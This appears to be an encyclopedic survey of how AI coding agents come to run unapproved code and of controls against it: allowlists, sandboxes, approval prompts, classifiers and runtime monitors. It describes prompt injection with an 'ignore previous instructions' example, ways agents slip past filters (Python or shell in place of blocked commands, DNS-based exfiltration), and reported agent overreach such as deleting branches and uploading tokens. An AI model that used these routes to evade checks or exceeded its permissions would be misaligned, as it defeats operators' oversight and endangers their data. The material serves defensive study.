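# Preventing unapproved code execution by generative AI systems: monitoring, isolation and government standards

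## How generative AI systems come to run code

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images or other material in response to a prompt. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude produce text, including program code. At first, a person copied the code, perhaps read it, and ran it. Developers now often connect the model to ordinary software that runs the code directly and sends the result back to the model for the next step. An *agent* is a generative model that is connected to tools in this way and chooses and carries out actions over several steps.

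Agents make an old security problem, *arbitrary code execution*, harder. The term means that someone can make a system run instructions that its operator did not choose or limit. Engineers treat this as a fault in conventional software and repair it. An agent that writes its own programs comes close to it by design, because its operator wants it to run code that nobody has seen before. The operator can still write a *policy* that states which actions the agent may take, and add controls to enforce it. *Unapproved code* is code that the policy does not permit. Some controls require approval before code runs. Others monitor the code as it runs, isolate it, or estimate whether an action is harmful. US civilian agencies and the Department of Defense are now writing such controls into standards and contracts.

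An agent differs from a chatbot in more than its ability to run code. As *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, an agent acts with delegated authority, so a bad output may become a database update or an operating system command. It also carries notes and half-finished plans from one step to the next, and it reads web pages, emails and documents whose authors may be hostile.

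### From text to a running program

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." The *agent runtime*, the ordinary software around the model, which many authors call a harness, turns the text into action.

Suppose an aircraft operator has an agent that reads maintenance records, writes Python programs to analyse them, and runs those programs. Under its policy, the agent may write only to a report folder and has no network access. An engineer asks it which hydraulic pumps are wearing out early.

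1. The runtime sends the model the question, along with a description of each available tool and the form its input must take.
2. The model returns a *tool call*, a structured request for the runtime to do something. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the parts: an identifier, the name of the tool and the input. Here the tool might be "run_python" and the input a script of forty lines. The script is still only text.
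3. The runtime parses the request (splits it into those parts) and hands the script to an interpreter, a program that reads source code and carries it out. Other agents use a shell, which *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through typed commands, defines as a command interpreter that parses commands and starts programs.
4. The interpreter runs the script. The operating system opens the record files, the script counts flight hours between pump replacements, and a table appears in the report folder.
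5. The runtime collects whatever the program printed, error messages included, and sends it to the model as more text. The model then either answers the engineer or issues another tool call.

OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documents a commercial tool in which a model can keep rewriting and rerunning failed code until it works. One question from the engineer may therefore produce a dozen scripts that the engineer has not seen. Anthropic offers a tool even closer to the maintenance example. The model writes Python and runs it in a container (a closed-off environment) with no internet access and only preinstalled program libraries.

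Between the second step and the third, the code exists but has not run. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime designed around this gap, in which the model proposes an action and the host software decides whether to authorise it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) says that checks at this point can include permission rules, validation of the tool's input and a pause for human approval.

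Once the script starts, what it can do depends on the account that runs it. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) notes that coding agents act under privileges delegated by a user or an automated process. If the account running the Python interpreter can alter maintenance records, the script can too, even if the model's prompt contains an instruction not to.

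Where the interpreter runs affects whether the customer's application can block code before it executes. Anthropic distinguishes tools that run in the customer's application from tools that run on Anthropic's servers. With server-side tools, several rounds of code may finish before the customer's application receives anything, so a check in that application usually comes too late to stop them.

### Four routes to unapproved code

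In the simplest case, no attacker is involved, and the model writes a script that oversteps the policy by mistake or because overstepping looks like the way to finish the task. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic about its coding agent, describes cases from an internal log in which the agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeagerness, which it distinguishes from honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for the agent's own, and from misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal of its own. The company wrote that it did not see such misalignment in practice. It wrote this before the summer of 2026, when agents under test broke into outside organisations'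 systems. In the maintenance office, an overeager agent might fail on a malformed date and write a second script that changes the date in the original record to fix the problem.

*Prompt injection* lets an outsider steer an agent through text in the material it reads, which the model treats as an instruction. David C explains this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* with the example of a recruitment system. The operator instructs a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as a command. Maintenance records have the same weakness because mechanics and outside contractors write the free-text remarks. A remark could tell the agent to run a certain "clean-up" command before any analysis.

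*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls this the indirect form because the attacker supplies material that the agent later processes. In the direct form, the user is the attacker. The paper also counts cases with no attacker, in which a badly worded request overrides the system's standing instructions. It cites CVE-2024-5565, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as a real case of generated code leading to arbitrary execution.

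David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection in the title of a December 2025 article. SQL is a language for querying databases, and for years attackers typed SQL commands into web forms that expected a name or an address. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which mark the user's input as data so that the database engine never interprets it as a command. Prompt injection persists because language models have no equivalent marking. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it, including both instructions and data. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that a less privileged party can trick it into using.

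This argument is based on how the models work and doesn't include a rate at which attacks succeed. Developers train models to resist injection, and some attempts fail. His advice is still sound for anyone who needs a guarantee. He recommends judging the impact as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call, which for the maintenance agent includes a Python interpreter.

A flaw in the agent runtime can let unapproved code run even if the model behaves well. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several ordinary bugs that can do this. A parser may execute part of a tool call that it should only read. A permission check may come after the action it was supposed to authorise. In the maintenance example, the runtime might build a path by joining the report folder's name to a file name from the model. If the file name begins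 with "../", which means "go up one folder", and the runtime doesn't check for this, the file lands among the records. Each part of such a runtime typically has all the agent's privileges, so no internal barrier contains the fault.

Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. Such flaws are therefore common in at least one widely discussed project, but the count covers disclosed weaknesses, not attacks, and cannot be applied to other runtimes. The researchers also wrote scanning rules specific to agents and tested them on 217 advisories held back for that purpose. Two existing code scanners found 21.7% and 13.8% of these with standard rules, and 66.8% and 75.1% with the new rules. On live code, the new rules raised so many doubtful alarms that people had to sort through them by hand.

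The last route is delayed execution, in which an agent writes code that it never runs itself and another system runs it later. This happens every day in software teams. As *The End of Code Review* (2026) points out, build systems and test runners start automatically on every push (an upload of code to a shared repository). Suppose a nightly job in the maintenance office loads any Python file it finds in the report folder to format the morning's charts. The agent is allowed to write to that folder, so saving a file there breaks no rule. At two in the morning, the file runs under the nightly job's account, which may well have network access.

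Checks on an agent's own actions can miss code that the agent writes to a file and that runs later. In the design that Anthropic describes, file edits inside the project folder skip the risk check because people can review them afterwards in the version history. That reasoning holds if someone reviews the edits before anything runs the file. The design does block some delayed execution by default, such as installing cron jobs, which are commands that a computer runs on a schedule.

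### How much researchers know about each route

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "Unexpected Code Execution" in its list for agents, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 records. Attacks on what the agent reads, such as prompt injection, appeared in 66% of the papers, but flaws at the point of action, such as code injection and escape from a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what code can reach), appeared in only four papers, or 4.7%. Only 3.5% dealt with agents that execute code.

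These percentages show where researchers have looked, not which route causes the most harm. Hossain and colleagues suspect that convenience explains the gap, since an injection experiment needs only access to a model, while an execution experiment needs a working agent. The 4.7% also looks low against their own taxonomy, which cites nine papers under action-layer headings. Presumably the smaller count covers only papers whose main subject was the action layer. A paper on an injection that ends in a running program belongs to both categories, but a count by main subject includes it in only one.

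Another weakness is that authors may name a threat without systematically testing it on a working agent, as *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) observes. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of malicious attacks on agents, reports that the evidence on defences also has gaps.

### Three meanings of "unapproved"

A policy can block a program because of its identity, behaviour or purpose. For example, the maintenance agent might write a script to answer the question about pumps. The script reads the records, calculates the replacement intervals and saves a table in the report folder. Its last eight lines change the date of an overdue inspection in one aircraft's original record, so that the aircraft no longer appears overdue.

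The script passes a check based on program identity. The operator keeps an *allowlist*, which permits the programs on it and refuses all others, and the Python interpreter is on the list. The operating system therefore starts Python, which runs whatever the file contains. Rules like this are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules allowing some shell commands in advance. It also reports that 43% had rules allowing any program in a language such as Python, though it is unclear whether that is a share of all users or only of those who had written rules. Anthropic considers rules this broad "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every command. An operator could instead list each script by its exact contents, but this agent writes new scripts all day, and each one would need approval.

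The script fails when judged by its behaviour, because it writes outside the report folder. A check can detect this from the file path alone, without information about pumps or inspections.

It also fails the test of purpose, because the engineer asked for an analysis and nobody authorised a change to an inspection date. It would still fail if the operator had given the agent write access to the records to correct spelling mistakes, even though the behaviour would then be within the rules. Jin and colleagues list these two problems as separate threats, one in which an agent modifies files outside the scope of its task and another in which it uses a legitimate capability for an unintended purpose. Purpose is the hardest test to automate because it depends on what the engineer meant and had the authority to request, which the script does not show.

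### What a control can promise

Vendors and officials use the word "control" for measures that offer very different guarantees. *Prevention* means that the forbidden action does not happen. If the operating system refuses the script write access to the records, the inspection date stays as it was. Prevention may stop only a single request, though. Some runtimes let an operator attach a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call and can block it. *YUL* (2026) explains in its account of coding agents that after a block, the model receives the hook's message and the agent can try a different call. A differently worded request for the same change may then pass.

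*Containment* assumes that bad code will sometimes run and limits the damage. A hijacked script without a network connection can still read every maintenance record and fill the report folder with nonsense, but it cannot send the records out. Containment works only if the limit is enforced, and a setting on a screen may not enforce it. An August 2026 version of the *Code interpreter* documentation from the software company orq.ai stated that the tool accepted and validated network settings but did not yet enforce them everywhere. Until enforcement was switched on, code kept its default access to the public internet.

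*Detection* relies on a person or program noticing unapproved code execution. Its value depends on how often they miss it and how quickly someone can respond. An alert about the altered inspection date is much more useful before the aircraft's next flight than after it.

A *record* only lets investigators work out later what happened. Jin and colleagues treat the lack of one as a threat in itself, because the operator cannot tell which tool call caused a failure. David C recommends logs that may cover the model's full input and output as well as its use of tools, and adds that failed calls can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. A record must be detailed enough to be useful. For the script that changed the inspection date, a log entry stating that Python ran for four seconds and finished without error would be accurate but useless to an investigator. The investigator needs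 the text of the script, the request that led to it and a list of the files it changed, all stored where the agent cannot write.

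## Approving code before it runs

A long-established way to stop unapproved code from running on a computer is to check each program's identity before it starts. Suppose the maintenance office keeps an allowlist of forty programs, including a spreadsheet, a web browser and the Python interpreter. When anyone tries to start a file, the following happens.

1. The operating system pauses the request and hands the file to a checking program.
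2. The checking program computes the file's *hash*, a short number of fixed length that depends on every byte in the file. Changing one byte gives a different hash, and for modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as the first.
3. The checking program looks for the hash on the allowlist. If it finds the hash, the file starts.
4. If not, it may look for a *digital signature*. A software publisher creates one from the file's hash and a private key that only the publisher holds. The checking program uses the publisher's public key to confirm that the signature belongs to this exact file. If it does, and the office has listed the publisher, the file starts.
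5. In every other case, the operating system refuses to start the file and logs the attempt.

This procedure guarantees that a file starts as a program only if the office listed it or a listed publisher signed it. A virus that arrives by email fails the check even if nobody has recognised it as a virus. The procedure checks only a file's identity, so an approved program with a serious bug still starts.

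Code approval also depends on the keys, the list and the checking program. An attacker who steals a publisher's private key can sign anything in the publisher's name. A list that identifies programs by file name instead of hash will allow any file with the right name. The checking program must check every attempt to start a program, and it must be impossible to swap the file between the check and the start.

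NIST, the US standards body, calls for allowlisting in one of its security controls. Allowlisting works best on machines whose software changes a few times a year, and less well with an agent that may write new software every few minutes.

### The interpreter problem

The pump script passes this check because Python is on the list. The runtime saves the script as "pumps.py" and sends the operating system a request to start Python with that file as input. The checking program computes the interpreter's hash, finds it unchanged since the last update, and allows the interpreter to start. Python then opens "pumps.py" the same way it would open a maintenance record. The operating system treats this as an approved program reading a file, whether or not the script contains the eight extra lines that change an inspection date.

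If each script were listed by its hash, a person would have to approve every new one. The runtime could avoid that delay by signing scripts automatically, but the signature would only prove that the script came from the agent. Code can also reach Python without a file, as text in the command that starts it.

Agent runtimes have a similar weakness in the rules that let certain commands run without an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 52 of them, a contributing cause was a filter that inspected a command's text but missed its effect. If a user blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files, an agent can still delete them with a line of Python. Attackers have also made permitted commands write files or run arbitrary code by adding arguments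 to them.

Longer lists do not solve this. One of the six runtimes that Zhong and colleagues compared had 122 default rules in 5,600 lines of code. Anthropic takes a different approach in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The mode suspends any user rule known to permit arbitrary code, such as a blanket rule for Python or for package managers' "run" commands, so that these commands reach the classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will inevitably be incomplete. Many ordinary developer tools start other programs. For instance, "cargo build" compiles a Rust project and also runs build scripts that came with other people's code. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a build script reads the user's login key while the prompt shows only the harmless-looking build command.

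The 290 reports come mostly from users who noticed harm and posted about it, so they show how these controls fail but not how often.

### Four ways to deal with the interpreter

The office could remove Python from the agent's machine. Identity checks would then work again, because somebody would have approved every program that could start. The agent could still answer questions from text the runtime gives it, but it could no longer run calculations on thousands of records.

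The office can restore some of that ability by writing *fixed tools*. The model chooses a tool and fills in the values, but all the code comes from the office. One tool, "replacement_intervals", might take a part number, a start date and an end date. Before running it, the runtime checks that the part exists in the catalogue and that both dates are valid. If the tool contains no instruction that writes to a record, the model cannot use it to change an inspection date, whatever values it fills in, unless the tool or the checks have a bug.

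The guarantee is strong, but the agent can compute only what somebody has written a tool for. If the engineer asks whether pumps fail sooner on aircraft based near the sea, and no tool combines pump data with home airports, the agent can't answer. The office will then probably add tools or let existing ones accept a wider range of inputs. A tool with a free-text "query" parameter that the database executes is an interpreter, so the agent can again run code that nobody has approved.

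Fixed tools also lose their value if the agent can still use a shell. The runtime can enforce a rule on its own file-reading tool, but it does not control what happens inside a shell command. This gap contributed to the misuse in 77 of the 290 reports. For example, after the runtime blocked the built-in tool from reading a file, the agent read the same file with a shell command. Zhong and colleagues add that agents rely on the shell because built-in tools cover only a fixed set of operations, and that some recent work even recommends giving agents only a shell.

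As a compromise, the agent can write new programs in a *restricted language* that can only read, filter and group records and do arithmetic. The language has no instruction for changing a record or opening a network connection, so a program written in it cannot request either. The operator must trust the language's interpreter, and the agent loses Python's statistics and charting libraries. Cutting Python down to a safe subset is risky because a Python program can inspect its own objects and reach forbidden functions through them. Deleting the "open" function, for example, does not remove every way to open a file. A program in a restricted language can also produce misleading results, for instance by leaving one aircraft out of the table.

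The last remedy keeps Python and scans each script before it runs. A simple scanner searches the source code for forbidden functions and file paths. It would catch the eight extra lines if they name the original record explicitly, but not if the script assembles the path from fragments or the change happens inside a library that the scanner did not read. A stricter scanner can reject everything it can't analyze, but this also blocks many harmless scripts. It is mathematically impossible for any scanner to classify every possible program correctly.

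Anthropic uses a language model to approve code before it runs. Anthropic instructs the model to judge the real effect of an action, so if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the model should evaluate the file's contents. A model can follow indirect code better than a text search can, but its verdict is an estimate and will sometimes be wrong.

### Model files that run code when loaded

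Unapproved code can also arrive inside a model. A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that an operator downloads as a file and loads into memory. Developers have long saved such files with *pickle*, Python's built-in method of *serialization* (turning objects in memory into a file). A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one kind of instruction calls a named function with given arguments. An attacker can name a function that runs operating system commands. Those commands run while the file loads, before the model produces any output, and with all the privileges of the account that loads it. The allowlist doesn't stop them, because it again detects only Python opening a file.

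A publisher can sign a model file so that the operator's software can verify the signature before opening it. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of the publisher's key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It offers no protection if the publisher is malicious, or if an attacker got into the publisher's systems before the signing.

*Data-only formats* leave out executable instructions. A safetensors file, for example, holds a header that lists the name, type and shape of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format cannot express a function call, so loading the file cannot run a command unless the loading software has a bug. Some models come with Python files that the operator must also run, and those files need separate approval.

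The two measures work well together because one establishes where the file came from and the other limits what it can do when it loads. Neither affects what the model writes afterwards. If someone has trained a model to slip harmful lines into its scripts, its weights can still carry a valid signature and load without problems. Code can be removed from the weights file because weights don't need to be a program, but the engineer's analysis does need to be one.

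### Human approval

A person who reads the pump script can see that it changes an inspection date and object that nobody asked for that. Such judgements about purpose are the main reason to have a person review code before it runs. Most coding agents offer some form of human approval, in which the runtime shows a proposed command and waits for the user to allow or deny it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that a user of Codex, the company's coding agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Governments also rely on review, and the Department of Defense has a rule on reviewing AI-written code.

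Developers say they do consider the purpose of a request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 63.6% said they checked unexpected requests more carefully. In addition, 56.1% said they would never give an agent administrator rights.

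The same survey suggests that many requests get little attention. Only 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. In addition, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the last one is probably too low. They recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media, so the sample may not represent developers in general.

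Usage data shows even higher approval rates. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press report on an Anthropic study, says that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

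Careful reviewers could have a 97% approval rate if 97% of the commands they saw were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. To measure reviewers' attention, someone has to insert a command that a careful reader would refuse.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment to test whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the response. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after fifty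 or more other prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The decline within sessions is the best available evidence for *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. The overall rate of 13.6% is a less certain guide to everyday work, because the testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and a wrong click had no consequences for them. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default.

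Anthropic supplemented the experiment with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose holders had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The objection about artificial conditions doesn't apply to real sessions, but users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would make it look worse than it is.

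### What happens when there are fewer prompts

Letting commands run freely inside a sandbox, and asking for approval only when the agent tries to leave it, may reduce fatigue by reducing the number of prompts. Anthropic introduced sandboxing features for Claude Code in October 2025, in *Beyond permission prompts*. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites the company's figure that automatic approval inside the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't show whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully, and the paper adds that the arrangement works only if the operator has configured the sandbox correctly.

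Another way is to give the remaining decisions to a second model. In Codex, a separate agent can review requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI separates the roles because training the main agent to complete tasks also pushes it to treat approval boundaries as obstacles. The reviewer can approve low-risk requests without asking the user, and can do the same for high-risk requests that the user has sufficiently authorised.

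Users can also write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, in tasks such as handling email and booking an airport trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed each action themselves. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

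| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but more of the excess actions went through. After statistical adjustment, the share of excess actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group asked to approve each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that ran in this group at the prompt, so the "allow" rules were not the main cause. Including setup time, the rules did not reliably save time.

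Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because late in recruitment Yan assigned new participants only to the group with rules. The approval rates in the table are also hard to compare, because people in that group saw prompts only in categories where they had chosen "ask". The lower rate of blocking does not have this second problem, because it counts all seven actions for everyone.

Some approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% of participants allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked for the call. A user who agrees to a helpful extra has arguably authorised it. This reasoning is harder to apply in the maintenance office, where the engineer who asks about pumps may have no authority to change inspection dates, and so could not authorise the change by clicking a button.

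Narrower permissions can reduce the damage when people approve prompts without reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, a system in which "always allow" covers only a stated boundary, such as one folder. In an ordinary runtime, the same button may grant unrestricted use of the tool. The paper's trial gave nine tasks to 16 people, 13 of whom said beforehand that they used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Only three said they read prompts carefully. With ConLeash, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary design, but a trial of 16 people can't establish how much damage this would prevent.

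*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses a simulation of 21,840 trials to test the effect of showing fewer approval prompts. It assumes that each prompt in a session makes the next approval more likely. The ranking of the approval policies changed with the assumed strength of this fatigue effect, so the simulation cannot identify the best policy. The paper concludes that cutting prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

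### Whether a reviewer can judge the code

Fatigue would matter less if each prompt gave users enough information to judge what they were approving. Many prompts show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security* identifies as the most common kind of approval prompt in commercial products and the least informative. The engineer cannot tell from "python3 pumps.py" what the forty lines in the file do. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative prompts among the causes in 31 of their 290 reports.

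Displaying the full code is less useful when users can't understand it or need a long time to check it. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense shell script that tested whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. It also offered to stop asking about that editing command. An engineer who knows hydraulics but not shell scripting could only guess what the script did. Even a programmer who can read such a script may take longer to check it than the agent took to write it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

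Supporters of human review can reply that automated reviewers struggle to judge purpose too. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which does not clearly authorise overwriting the shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

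That reply supports careful review, which Anthropic's experiment suggests is rare. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of them. Adding those testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, testers refused only about one in six dangerous commands.

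It may be better to ask people to approve things they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely concern style or design rather than safety, but they show that users do not approve everything automatically. An engineer can easily notice that a plan for analysing pump wear includes the step "correct inspection dates". However, a plan describes only the planned work, and the script the agent later writes may do something else.

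People can also review the effects of code instead of its text. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The engineer would see that a script had modified one aircraft's original record, which is easier to judge than forty lines of Python. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes waited for the user's decision. This moves approval from before the code runs to before its changes become permanent. Discarding changes cannot undo a leak, so YoloFS still requires the user's approval before the agent reads sensitive files.

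If the office does want a person to approve scripts in advance, it can also check that the approved script is the one that runs. The runtime records the hash of the script the engineer read and runs only a file with that hash, so it won't run a script that the agent changed after approval. Approval still "protects only the effects it is asked about" (*Approve What, Exactly?*), so the engineer's approval doesn't cover a library that the script loads or a second script that it writes for the nightly job to run.

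## What a runtime monitor can enforce in principle

Anyone who approves a script in advance has to predict what it will do. A *runtime monitor*, a program that observes actions while a system runs and can record, block or alter them, can check each action when the script attempts it. When "pumps.py" tries to open an original maintenance record for writing, the monitor receives the file path and the type of access and can block the attempt, even if the script assembled the path from fragments. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have worked out which policies a monitor can enforce. Their results hold for any program, including scripts that a language model writes.

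### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them wrote their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) assumed that one of these users was malicious and would look for a flaw that gave them control of the operating system. Operating systems then had 100,000 or more instructions, many running with full privileges, and nobody could check them all.

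Anderson's answer was the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, a device or another program. It compares the attempt with what the program's user may do, and it distinguishes reading from writing. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that implement it:

- It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can rely on a check that the checked program can alter.
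- The system must invoke it every time, even when the operating system itself makes the access.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can show it is complete and correct.

Many controls in agent runtimes don't meet these requirements. A permission check isn't tamper-proof if its settings are in a file that the agent's scripts can edit. An agent can bypass a check that covers the built-in file tool but not shell commands. A language model that approves actions is far too large to verify, because nobody knows how to analyse billions of weights and prove that its verdicts are always right. Such a model may still block many unapproved actions, but its operator has to rely on measurements instead of proof.

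Anderson cautioned that the mechanism only constrains running programs and is "not a model of secure computing". Someone must still decide who may do what, and the system must still verify each user's identity. The reference monitor remains the ideal for this kind of control, and NIST's catalogue of security controls includes it by name.

### Policies that a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

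Anderson described how to build a monitor but not what it could enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies can be enforced by monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He represents a run as a finite or infinite sequence of steps. A step can be as small as one machine instruction or as large as a tool call.

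In Schneider's definition, a security policy is a condition on the set of all runs that a program can produce. A monitor has much less to work with, because it observes only the run in progress and only up to the present step. A policy therefore has to meet three conditions before a monitor of this type can enforce it:

1. The policy judges each run by itself, whatever the program might have done in other runs.
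2. If a partial run breaks the policy, no later step can repair it. The monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope of a repair, since the program might end before the repair comes.
3. Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the term in 1977, and it has a narrower meaning than "safety" in ordinary speech. Let P be the set of permitted runs, σ a run, σ[..i] the first i steps of that run, and τ any sequence of steps that might follow. P is a safety property if, for every run σ:

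σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

In words, every forbidden run has a definite point by which the violation has happened, and nothing that comes later can undo it.

"The script never writes outside the report folder" is a safety property, because the first write to another folder violates it. "The script eventually unlocks every record it locks" is not a safety property, because however long a record has been locked, the script might unlock it at the next step. A monitor that lets the script continue can never establish a violation, and stopping the script while a record is still locked may cut short a run that would have met the requirement.

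Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property. If the deadline is 1,000 steps, the monitor can stop the script before step 1,001. The script then hasn't broken the rule, but the record may still be locked, in which case someone has to unlock it. If the deadline is ten seconds, a monitor can detect a violation but cannot prevent it, because time keeps passing after the script stops. Schneider concluded that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties, and that they cannot enforce all of them.

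*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) corrected problems in the earlier description of what monitors enforce. Basin and colleagues (2012) distinguished the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. This distinction is useful for agents because some of their actions take place on a vendor's servers, and the customer's monitor receives only a report of them.

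Safety properties can also be combined. A program running under several monitors has to satisfy all of their policies, so the maintenance office can write one rule for files and another for the network, and test each separately.

### A monitor with two states

Suppose the maintenance office relaxes its policy to let the agent request part prices from a manufacturer's website. Some maintenance records are restricted because they belong to an accident investigation, so the office adopts the rule "no network transmission after reading a restricted record", which is close to Schneider's first example.

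Schneider writes such rules as *security automata*, each with a set of states and a table of the allowed moves between them. This rule needs two states, here called Clean and Exposed, and every run starts in Clean.

| Current state | Script reads a restricted record | Script transmits | Script does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, move to Exposed | Allow | Allow |
| Exposed | Allow | No move: stop the script | Allow |

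The monitor runs this automaton alongside the script. Before each step takes effect, the monitor looks up the step in the table row for the current state. If the row contains a move for that step, the monitor allows the step and updates the state. Otherwise, it stops the script.

Two scripts that request a price and read a restricted record can get different results:

| Step | Permitted run | State afterwards | Forbidden run | State afterwards |
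|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests a part price | Clean | Reads a restricted record | Exposed |
| 2 | Reads a restricted record | Exposed | Calculates intervals | Exposed |
| 3 | Calculates intervals | Exposed | Tries to request a part price | Monitor stops the script |
| 4 | Writes the report | Exposed | | |

A filter that judges each action separately could not tell these runs apart, because a price request is harmless in one and forbidden in the other. The monitor can tell them apart by remembering one bit. Some safety properties need memory that grows without limit, but Schneider saw no sign that real security policies do. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which extends this theory to agents that use tools, also uses a gate with finite memory.

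The guarantee depends on how the office defines "transmits". Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and that the definition has to include them all. For example, before a computer contacts a website, it usually sends the site's name to a server on the network, which returns a numerical address. A script could put restricted data into that name. If the office did not count these lookups as transmissions, the automaton would allow this in either state. The definition of "reads a restricted record" can have similar gaps, such as omitting a copy of the record in a backup folder.

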